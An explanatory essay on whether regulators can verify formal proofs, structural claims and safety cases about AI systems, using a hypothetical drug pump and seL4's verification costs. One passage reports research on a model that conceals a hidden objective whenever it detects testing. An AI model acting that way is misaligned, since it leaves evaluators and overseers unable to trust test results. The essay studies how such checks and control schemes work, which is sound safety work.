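# Can regulators verify formal and structural safety claims about AI systems, and how does the cost of checking compare with the cost of building?

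## What a regulator would be asked to check

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand evidence about a product and to restrict its use. Aviation authorities and medicines agencies do this work, and governments are now creating similar duties for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the evidence about AI systems comes from tests in which the developer, or an outside reviewer such as an auditor or a research institute, feeds the system many inputs and records what it does. An outside reviewer has no legal power and sees only what the developer agrees to show.

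Some researchers think that developers of the riskiest systems should supply stronger evidence than test results, either a mathematical proof or a structured argument from the system's design that certain harms cannot happen. This appeals partly because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to confirm once it is written down, so a regulator with a small staff might be able to check the work of a developer with a very large one. How much this saves depends on what the regulator receives and which costs the comparison includes.

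### Three claims about one pump

A hypothetical hospital pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Every five minutes, a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than rules a programmer wrote) reads the patient's measurements and outputs a dose. A second program, the limiter, is a few dozen lines long and sits between the network and the pump's motor. It compares each dose with a stored maximum and blocks any that is higher. The maker wants a licence and could file any of three claims.

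The company could report that it ran the pump through many treatments and found no overdose. This is a behavioural claim, meaning a claim about what a system does, and it is supported by tests.

The maker could instead claim that every dose passes through the limiter. This is a structural claim, which means that the system is safe because of how it is built. The evidence would be the wiring diagram, the source code and a list of everything that can drive the motor. The claim doesn't depend on how good the network's judgement is. It would be false if anything could drive the motor without going through the limiter, such as a maintenance mode or a manual override that somebody forgot to list.

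Or it could file a proof that the limiter's code never passes on a dose above the maximum. This is a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a precise statement, called the specification. If L is the maximum and f(r) is the dose the limiter passes on when the network requests r, the specification here is that f(r) ≤ L for every r.

"Every" includes values that a tester might not think of. Most programming languages have a special value meaning "not a number", which results from dividing zero by zero, and any greater-than comparison with it is false. A limiter that blocks a request only "if the request is greater than L" would therefore pass this value to the motor. An attempted proof would fail at that point, provided that the mathematical model of the code treats numbers the way the real machine does.

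The regulator would need to check all of these claims, because a dose above L could still reach the patient if it bypassed the limiter or if the limiter had a bug. Together, the structural claim and the formal guarantee ensure that no single dose exceeds L, whatever the network does. The network can still give the patient too little of the drug, or request the maximum dose every five minutes all night.

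### How far clean tests go

A regulator might want more than the test report because a run of clean tests only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose each dose has the same independent chance p of being an overdose. The chance of n clean doses in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that clean run would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death. By this rule, 300 such operations are still compatible with a death rate of one in a hundred.

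The maker therefore needs about three million doses without an overdose to bound the pump's overdose rate at one in a million. A pump that doses every five minutes delivers roughly 105,000 doses a year, so a hundred pumps could deliver that many in three and a half months. That is feasible, but ten thousand pumps in hospitals would deliver 2.9 million doses a day, and the bound would still allow almost three overdoses daily. A bound a thousand times tighter would take three billion doses without an overdose, or about 28,500 pump-years.

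Aviation faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a typical requirement for flight software, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a first failure is about ten billion hours, or over a million years. With ten thousand copies, it is still 114 years. The paper identifies an exception for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. The pump, at twelve requests an hour, would need about 380 years by the same formula, or one year on 380 computers.

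For some systems, computing power makes it possible to run a large number of failure-free trials in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but point out that doubt remains about the simulator and the program that decides whether each simulated outcome counts as a failure. If the simulated patient is inaccurate, even three billion failure-free doses are weak evidence that the system is safe for a real one.

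A clean record also does not carry over automatically when the maker changes the software, which AI developers do routinely. Butler and Finelli examined statistical models that estimate the changed program's failure rate by extrapolating from how fast the rate fell as programmers removed earlier bugs. In six experimental programs, the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the aviation target would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

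All of this arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The conclusion is only probable because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. The 95% upper bound is three failures per million miles, and even that holds only while driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers learn that the new cars always yield and start to cut them off, the test miles no longer represent real use.

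An AI system may itself cause its behaviour in tests to differ from its behaviour in use. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments and argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a system has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective whenever it detects a test produces the same test results as a model that never had one, so no number of clean trials can distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu consider testing sufficient for narrower properties, such as bias or whether a system has a given capability. For hidden objectives, they propose letting reviewers examine a model's internal workings rather than requiring proofs, but admit that this method is not yet mature enough to supply the missing evidence on its own.

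Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) go further in *Beyond Benchmarks*, concluding that no benchmark, whatever its size, can show how a neural network will behave in future. A crash test at 56 km/h is informative about crashes at 40 km/h because we know from physics that less deceleration means less force, but nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the 3/n rule requires no theory of how the system works if the trials are a random sample of real use. A theory would justify extrapolating to conditions outside the sample. Regulators usually need to do this, since people will put a widely used AI system to uses that nobody sampled, and some of them will be trying to make it fail.

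The limiter provides a small theory of this sort. It maps every possible request to a bounded dose, including requests from a network that has learned something bizarre.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI scheme

Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for AI systems in general. Their scheme, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally, the guarantee is a proof certificate, which a simple program can check without repeating the search that found the proof. They add that the specification should encode the risks society is willing to accept, preferably after collective deliberation, and that the world model should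 cover every future effect that bears on the specification.

The proof about the limiter needs almost no world model, because f(r) ≤ L only relates a program's inputs to its outputs. Proving that "no patient receives a harmful amount of the drug" would require a model of how quickly different patients clear the drug, how concentrated the bag is and what nurses do when the alarm sounds. Researchers dispute whether anyone can write such a model for an AI system in open-ended use. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

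Errors in the model also weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification that provably holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, this lower bound falls to about 37% over a thousand steps.

A regulator would want to know what a developer means by "guarantee", because the word can cover more than proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which provides no quantitative assurance, to level 10, which provides a proof concise enough for people to read and check themselves. They ask for level 8 or above where the guarantee has to be strong. A level 8 verifier searches for failures and can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure,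 and a formal proof is the special case where that bound is zero.

According to a footnote, confirming a proof is much easier than finding an algorithm together with a proof that it complies. The proof checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code, and people have to understand that code but not the AI system or the proof.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on the scheme since 2024. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the programme's original aim, a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within limits that a checked proof supports. By late November 2025, ARIA (2025) had abandoned the selection of a team for the machine-learning part and wanted the programme's modelling and proof tools to serve more uses, including software and hardware verification. In May 2026 Ammann, in the second version of the programme's thesis,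 also titled *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into those tools and judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme's first target is now cybersecurity, where the thing to verify is mostly ordinary software, so the task is closer to proving the limiter than to proving the network.

### Safety cases

A developer that cannot prove its system is safe can still make a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk when used in a stated way. The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. A regulator may both review the case and make the decision. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing.

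A safety case has four parts. The scope specifies the system and its conditions of use. The objectives define "safe enough", which in an example from Buhl and colleagues means less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments break the objectives down into smaller claims, which the evidence supports. For the pump, a safety case might argue that harm requires an overdose, an underdose or a mechanical fault. It could then offer the proof that the limiter prevents large single doses, clinical trials to address underdosing, and maintenance records to address mechanical faults.

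A proof can therefore be one piece of evidence inside a safety case. Every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a machine can check it, and if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But a new fact, such as a fourth way to harm the patient, can overturn a step in a safety case. No program can tell whether the list of hazards is complete, so a person who knows pumps has to read the case and try to think of what is missing.

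This makes a safety case flexible but easy to get wrong. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, that critics say they create false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence to settle the disagreement. In 2024 they judged that safety case methods for frontier AI were at an early stage and that the capacity to review such cases still had to be built.

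### What the regulator has to decide, and who pays

If the pump's maker files the proof, the regulator has to check whether the proof is valid, whether it applies to the pump in the hospital, and whether it proves the right statement.

The proof checker settles whether the proof follows, and for something the size of the limiter it should need no more than seconds.

Checking the proof cannot settle whether it applies to the deployed pump. The proof concerns a model of some version of the code. The maker may have shipped a later version, the compiler may have introduced a fault, or the service port may reach the motor directly. Ammann treats this as an open problem for proofs that pass between organisations, because anyone who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. A regulator who receives a formal guarantee therefore has to examine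 a structural claim as well.

The regulator would also have to check the statement itself. If a patient can safely take 4L in an hour, a pump that delivers L every five minutes gives three times that amount, even though f(r) ≤ L remains true throughout. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), which proposes that AI agents attach short machine-checkable certificates to consequential actions, acknowledges the same limit. A certificate proves the encoded statement under stated assumptions, and any gap between that statement and what people wanted is left to governance.

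The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what its readers think it means, including the checker, the specification, the assumptions and the hardware. As AI takes over more of the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions. It would help to know how often these are wrong in practice, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

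Checking and building involve four separate costs, and people who disagree about how much cheaper checking is than building are often comparing different pairs of them.

| Cost | What it pays for | In the pump's case |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Designing and making the system | Training the network, writing the limiter, making the hardware |
| Proving | Finding the proof or constructing the argument | Writing f(r) ≤ L in a formal language and proving it of the code |
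| Checking | Running the proof checker on a finished certificate | Computer time |
| Review | Human judgement on the specification, the assumptions and the match with the deployed system | A pharmacologist to question L, an engineer to trace the wiring, someone to compare software versions |

Checking a proof can take far less work than finding it, as in the needle-in-a-haystack analogy. For the pump, checking looks even easier when compared with building the whole product, but only because the proof covers a few dozen lines of code and almost all of the product's cost lies elsewhere. Reviewing the specification could take more or less work than proving that the code meets it. Working out the right L for premature babies, for example, may well take longer than proving that the limiter enforces it.

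For a regulator's budget, the important comparison is between the cost of review and the cost of building, because the developer normally pays for building and proving, and checking a proof costs next to nothing. The needle comparison gives no information about how those two costs compare. If the developer files a safety case without a proof, there is no certificate to check, so all of the regulator's spending on it goes to review.

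## What theory says about finding a proof and checking it

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for relying on easy checking in *Provably safe systems*. They point out that no AI, however capable, can prove a false theorem. People could therefore accept a proof from a system they don't trust, provided they trust the program that checks it. The checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express all of mainstream mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Their plan allows an AI to write the software and the proof that the software is safe, but not the checker.

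Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of length 40. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to speed up the search, partly by splitting proofs into pieces. If a 40-symbol proof divides into two independent halves, the search covers only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, or about 2.1 million. The checker's work stays the same, so a faster search narrows the gap between the effort of finding a proof and the effort of checking it.

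### Certificates and who supplies them

Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size n of the problem. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and slow if that number grows like 2ⁿ. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast program can answer. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate that a fast program can check. The question "Does this statement have a proof of at most n symbols?" is in NP because the proof itself is the certificate.

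Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have answers that are easy to check but that no fast method can always find. Nobody has proved this. Even if it is true, it concerns the hardest cases of a problem as they grow larger, so it can't be used to calculate how much work it takes to find a particular proof.

Programmers can use the asymmetry before the theorem is proved. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y, which the user has to trust. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, and a separate checker accepts only if w shows that y is the right answer for x. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn traces the idea back to al-Khwarizmi's checks on multiplication. He and Stefan Näher adopted it in 1995 as the design principle for a large software library, and he, Ross McConnell and two co-authors surveyed the field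 in 2010.

One of Mehlhorn's examples translates into a storage problem. A hospital wants to know whether it can store its chemicals in two cabinets without putting any two that react with each other in the same one. If the answer is yes, the witness is a list of which chemical goes where, and the checker confirms that each reactive pair is split between the cabinets. If the answer is no, the witness is a ring with an odd number of chemicals, each of which reacts with the next. The chemicals in the ring would have to alternate between cabinets, but because their number is odd, the last would share a cabinet with the first, with which it reacts. So "no" also has a short witness, even though it is a claim about every possible arrangement.

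The user has to trust only the checker and the small theorem about odd rings. Mehlhorn thinks it is feasible to verify both formally. He adds that a company could keep its program secret and publish only the checker, which would appeal to AI developers who don't want to show a regulator their code.

George Necula applied the same division of labour to software safety in the 1990s. Operating systems often have to run code from strangers. A digital signature shows who wrote the code, but even trustworthy programmers make mistakes. In Necula's proof-carrying code, the user sets a safety policy, for example that a program never reads memory outside its own area. The producer ships the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The user's machine works out from the code it received the exact statement that needs proving, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes that statement.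 If someone has altered the code on the way, the statement changes too, and the old proof either fails or shows that the altered code also obeys the policy.

For the pump, this would remove some of the doubt about whether the proof applies to the deployed version. The pump could reject any limiter that came without a valid proof of f(r) ≤ L. That check still wouldn't detect a service port that reaches the motor directly.

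Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the arrangement from simple memory rules to hardware, so that graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety. They compare this to drug approval, with machines enforcing the rules. They would leave the specification to people, with AI helping to make it complete.

### Proving that no input causes harm

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms, and on the fact that a computer has only finitely many states.

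This guarantees that a proof exists but puts no useful limit on its length. A device with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A proof that checked each state separately would have more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Proof length is a problem because safety claims usually cover every case. Suppose the maker of the pump claims that the neural network, without the limiter, never requests a dose above L for any readings within a stated range. A single set of readings for which the network requests more than L would refute the claim, but to confirm it the maker has to show that no such readings exist. Such questions belong to the class co-NP, where a "no" answer has a short certificate (here, the counterexample) but a "yes" answer may not.

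Some claims in co-NP do have short proofs, as in the chemicals example. All of them do if and only if NP equals co-NP. Most computer scientists think the two are different, an unproved conjecture that is stronger than P ≠ NP. If they are right, any proof system a regulator adopts will leave some true claims whose shortest proofs grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the claim, perhaps exponentially.

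Neural networks are among the hard cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They asked whether a given network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. If the output conditions describe harm, "yes" means that some input meeting the input conditions produces a harmful output. The question is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that every other question in NP can be translated into it quickly.

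People often shorten the result to "verifying neural networks is NP-complete", as does the main text of *Reluplex*. The shorthand leaves out which answer is easy to certify. A regulator hopes the answer is "no", meaning that no input violates the property, and certifying that answer is the co-NP side of the problem.

The proof shows how to build logic puzzles out of ReLUs. For a condition such as "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. It computes "not a" as 1 − a. The outputs for n such conditions add up to n exactly when all of them hold. So a method that could give a short proof of safety for every network with no harmful inputs could also give a short proof for every puzzle of this type that has no solution. Researchers don't expect such a method to exist.

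Suppose someone finds readings for which the pump's network requests too large a dose. The regulator can confirm this by running the network once on those readings. If nobody has found any, the maker has to cover every way the network could behave. Each ReLU is either active (passing its value on) or inactive (returning zero). Over the stated range of readings, some units never change state, but suppose 30 do. Fixing the state of every unit gives one case, in which the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether that case contains a harmful input. If it doesn't, they also supply a short certificate, a set of multipliers that combines the case's inequalities into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

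Each case is quick to check, but with 30 undecided units there may be 2³⁰ cases, or about 1.07 billion. At a millisecond per case, checking all the certificates takes twelve days. With 40 undecided units, it takes 35 years. A proof that lists the cases one by one saves the regulator almost no time, because reading it takes about as long as working through the cases from scratch.

The count is a worst case, because many combinations are impossible and a single argument can often rule out a large group of them. Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore many of the ReLUs, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says the main trick is to delay splitting into cases for as long as possible, and notes that the number of cases can still explode. Only experiments on real networks can show how often that happens.

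The maker could also add one ReLU to the network. If the original network requests a dose r, the modified one would output L − max(0, L − r), which equals r when r is below L, and L otherwise. Since a ReLU never returns a negative number, the output can't exceed L, and this proof is equally short for a network of 30 units or 30 billion. The added ReLU works like the earlier limiter, except that it reduces an excessive dose to L instead of blocking it. The exponential count applied to a network trained without regard for proof.

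### Letting the regulator ask questions

If a regulator can ask questions, a developer may be able to convince it of a claim that has no known short written proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The rules must guarantee completeness, meaning that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false claim except with some small probability s.

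Suppose a controller reads 30 on-off switches, and its maker claims that none of the 2³⁰ settings opens a certain valve. The rule for opening the valve is a logical formula, which the verifier turns into a polynomial p by writing "x and y" as x·y and "not x" as 1 − x. Then p is 1 for settings that open the valve and 0 for all others, so the maker's claim is that p sums to zero over all settings. The maker and the verifier both work modulo a large prime q, keeping only the remainder after dividing by q.

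The questioning goes like this:

1. The prover leaves the first switch as an unknown X, adds up p over all settings of the other 29, and sends the result, a polynomial g(X).
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0. It then picks a random number r and asks the prover to show that, with the first switch replaced by r, the sum really is g(r).
3. They repeat this for the other switches, each time checking against the value from the round before.
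4. After 30 rounds no switches remain, and the verifier computes p once for its 30 random numbers and compares.

If some setting opens the valve, the true g fails the check in step 2, so a lying prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The random r will almost certainly miss those points, which leaves the prover with another false sum to defend in the next round. This repeats until the verifier computes p itself. The chance that a lying prover passes every check is at most 30d/q. If d is 100 and q is about 2⁶¹, that is roughly one in 770 trillion.

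The verifier does little work in each of the thirty rounds, but a prover using brute force must compute p about 54 billion times for the first round alone. With 300 switches, no computer could do this. The questions make the claim easy to check but do not help the developer find out whether it is true.

This works for a wide range of claims. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) explains that interactive proofs exist for exactly the questions in PSPACE, the class a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of co-NP, so it includes the claim that a given ReLU network has no harmful input.

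Two provers who can't talk to each other make the verifier stronger still, because it can compare their answers, like a detective who questions two suspects separately. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that, as a consequence, any written proof can be converted into a somewhat longer one that a verifier can check by reading a tiny random sample. In principle, then, the regulator could check even the billion-case proof about the pump's network in less than twelve days, though somebody would still have to produce the billion cases first.

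The prover has much less work to do when the claim is about a computation that it can carry out anyway. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) gives two protocols of this type in which the prover's extra work is no more than a constant or logarithmic factor. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which had support from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, applies such "doubly-efficient" proofs to AI safety, and *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies a related kind to model evaluation. A developer could use a doubly-efficient proof to show that a particular network produced the reported results on ten thousand tests. The regulator would not have to repeat the tests, but they would still cover only a sample of the network's behavior.

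### Models that prove each answer

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) make the neural network the prover. The network gives an answer and then responds to questions from a verifier that people have written and proved sound. For every input, the verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability, even if the network was built with full knowledge of how the verifier works.

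Researchers trained a network to compute greatest common divisors and prove the results. For 1071 and 462, the answer is 21, and a standard certificate is the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. The checker only has to confirm that the equation holds and that 21 divides both numbers, without examining how the network found the answer or the equation.

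Amit and colleagues propose training such a model either on records of successful exchanges between an honest prover and the verifier, or by rewarding the model when the verifier accepts. Neither method makes the model reliable on every input. If the model convinces the verifier with probability β on inputs drawn from some distribution, it is correct with probability at least β − s on the same distribution. For example, if β is 99% and s is 1%, it is correct at least 98% of the time. On unfamiliar inputs the model may fail far more often, but the verifier will still reject nearly all of its wrong answers.

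A regulator could therefore license the verifier and largely ignore the model, as long as the system acts only on answers that the verifier has accepted. Somebody has to review that condition, which is a structural claim. The bigger difficulty is that the verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer. Such a definition exists for greatest common divisors, but nobody has written one for the best dose for a particular patient, and Amit and colleagues leave aside the question of which tasks permit a verifier. The verifier must also use less computation than an honest prover, since otherwise it could do the task itself.

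### Does Rice's theorem rule this out?

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This seems to rule out verifying safety claims about AI systems.

Suppose a regulator had a tool that could always tell whether a program ever opens the valve. Take any program P that has nothing to do with the valve, and write a new program that runs P and then opens the valve. The tool would raise an alarm exactly when P eventually stops. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every P, whether P stops, so the tool cannot exist.

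A regulator, however, doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. It can refuse any program submitted without a proof it can check. It will then reject some safe programs, and developers will have to write software whose safety is easy to prove. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent them from doing so. No method can determine for every program whether it stops, but a program that counts down from ten and exits clearly does.

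A fixed neural network running in a computer's finite arithmetic has a finite number of possible inputs, so trying them all would eventually settle whether a claim about its behavior is true. The main obstacle is that the number of inputs grows exponentially with input size, not Rice's theorem. The theorem becomes relevant again if the network can write programs and run them.

Many critics have a less formal worry. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes researchers who suspect that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is most likely impossible. This is an intuition about difficulty, and no theorem supports it for systems that people design with a proof in mind. It is a stronger objection to systems produced by training.

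Tegmark and Omohundro largely concede this. They expect that powerful systems with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose internals they call "far too messy" for easy verification. They think networks are good at learning, and that ordinary code can run what the networks have learned just as efficiently. They suggest either having an AI write its own knowledge as code or having a second AI extract that knowledge from the first one's internals. They admit that the first approach may require an AI with human-level general intelligence, which some researchers think would come too late to help.

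Designing a system so that its safety can be proved gets around Rice's theorem, but it can add to the cost of building. Adding a limiter costs little. Replacing a language model with readable code that does the same job could cost more than building the model did, and nobody knows whether it can be done. A comparison that counts only the regulator's work omits this expense, which falls under building and proving.

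### Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), disagree about whether verification is easier than generation beyond textbook problems. Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample based on Turing's result. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but no method can verify for every program whether it stops. Wentworth thinks people believe verification is easier because they have in mind problems in NP, which are defined as those whose solutions are easy to verify.

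Christiano replied that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought Wentworth's example depended on borderline instances. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile. If he asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one he receives does, he can send it back.

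Wentworth replied that verification is hard because it has to cover all possible inputs, especially when an adversary is searching for inputs that fool the verifier. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and he expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano countered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegating work to AI.

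Another participant in the discussion noted that "verify" was being used for two different tasks. Deciding whether a program computes a given function is impossible in general, but checking whether a given text is a valid proof that it does is easy. The halting example is therefore a much weaker objection to Tegmark and Omohundro, who have the producer supply a proof, though it still applies when a regulator receives only the program.

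Software security is the closest example to a regulator's task, because it combines a universal claim with an adversary. Wentworth says that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. Christiano agrees that this holds for arbitrary software, but points out that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once found, so AI systems could search for holes and people could check what they report. He asks for an example of a hole that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they don't exist. Christiano answers that he looked at some entries from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

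Christiano's method gives a regulator a good way to reject applications but a much weaker ground for approving them. A rival company or a hired attacker submits a flaw, and the regulator confirms it with little work, just as one forward pass confirms a bad reading for the pump. But as someone objected in the same discussion, fixing one reported problem after another never shows that none are left.

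The fraud example fits supervision after approval, where a decent chance of being caught deters cheating and a missed case does limited damage. Paper review is closer to reading a safety case. For safety cases where the possible harm is catastrophic, Wentworth's harsher version seems the better guide, since a single missed error may cause that harm.

A regulator with the legal power to refuse a licence can demand a wide margin and a design that is easy to prove things about, and can keep sending the application back until it gets both. An outside reviewer can't insist on either and may receive an arbitrary program with no proof. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that much of his disagreement with Christiano about AI stems from different views on whether verifying solutions is generally easy, because if it is, people can delegate almost anything. For regulators,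 verification will be easy only for properties that someone can state precisely and that developers have to prove.

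## Measured costs in verified software and mathematics

Complexity theory can't give the cost of verifying a particular system. The best-documented figures come from seL4, an operating-system kernel that a research group in Sydney built and verified between 2005 and 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is small for a kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, because it leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs.

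### What the seL4 team proved

In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the kernel at three levels of detail. The top level is the specification, which states what each operation does but not how. For example, it lets the kernel choose any ready program to run next. The middle level describes how the kernel chooses, which is by searching queues in order of priority. The bottom level is the C code. Two proofs connect the levels by showing that every step the lower version can take matches a step the higher version allows. The C code therefore never does anything the specification doesn't permit.

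Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. An example could be that in a list where each item points to the next and previous ones, every backward pointer leads to the right item. The proof must cover every part of the kernel that writes to memory, not only the code that edits the list, because any of those parts could break the invariant. The team proved about 80 invariants for the middle level, and establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the proof between the top and middle levels.

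The proof covers 7,500 lines of C. It leaves out the 1,200 lines that boot the kernel and originally assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

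### Reconciling the person-years

Published totals for the seL4 work range from 20 to 25 person-years because they count different things. *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives 25 for design, documentation, coding and proof together. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives about 25 for the verification, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, and about 12 for the kernel proof itself. A 2012 trade article claimed that developing software this way costs 25 times as much as developing it with no verification or testing. Team member Toby Murray (2015), when asked about this on the project's mailing list, guessed that the writer had misread the 25 person-years and recommended the team's 2014 paper as the authoritative source.

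That paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), puts the total at 22.7 person-years. Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years, with two spent on a prototype in another language and about two months on the C code. The correctness proof took the other 20.5, with 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, 11 on the two proofs and 0.5 on writing the specifications. The proofs and specifications together took 11.5, which probably explains Klein's "about twelve". Most of these figures are the team's rough estimates rather than timesheet records.

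| Cost | Person-years | Multiple of building cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the kernel | 2.2 | 1 |
| Proving, with tools and specifications | 20.5 | 9.3 |
| Proving, the two seL4 proofs only | 11 | 5 |
| Proving a similar new kernel (team's estimate) | 6 | 2.7 |

The multiple of 9.3 comes from a research project that had to invent its methods. With the tools in place, a developer would face a multiple closer to 2.7, but that figure is a forecast by people who believed in the method, and it assumes a team that already has the skills.

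Checking the seL4 proofs takes hours. Gerwin Klein (2016) told a user that the full set ran in about six hours on an ordinary four-core desktop computer. *The seL4 GitHub Test Suite* (Klein, 2022) gives a time of three to four hours on a rented machine with 16 virtual processors. These runs checked far more than the original proof, which was 200,000 lines long including libraries and generated parts. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the proofs had by then grown to well over a million lines.

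If a working year has 1,800 hours, a six-hour check takes about 1/660 of the time that people spent building the kernel and 1/6,000 of the time they spent on the proof. The gap is much wider in money because an hour of computer time costs less than an hour of an engineer's time. The 2014 paper gives a total cost of $362 per line, or about $3.1 million for 8,700 lines, which works out to $139,000 per person-year. At that rate, the kernel cost roughly $305,000 to build and $2.8 million to prove correct. Four hours on the rented machine cost about $3 at Amazon's list price of around 70 cents an hour, so checking cost about a millionth as much as proving and a hundred-thousandth as much as building.

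Neither ratio includes review. Klein says that a certification body would still have to examine the specification, its properties and the mathematical model of the C language by hand. The model of C can be reused for other products, but the 4,900-line specification cannot. A reviewer who accepts the proof can skip 7,500 lines of C but has to read a specification about two-thirds as long. The scheduling example suggests that the specification is easier to understand than the code.

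The team counted only its own hours, so any figure for outside review is a guess. Writing the specification took four person-months. If a regulator needed as long to examine it, review would take about 15% of the effort of building the kernel. Review would still take less effort than building, but by a factor of six or seven rather than a hundred thousand.

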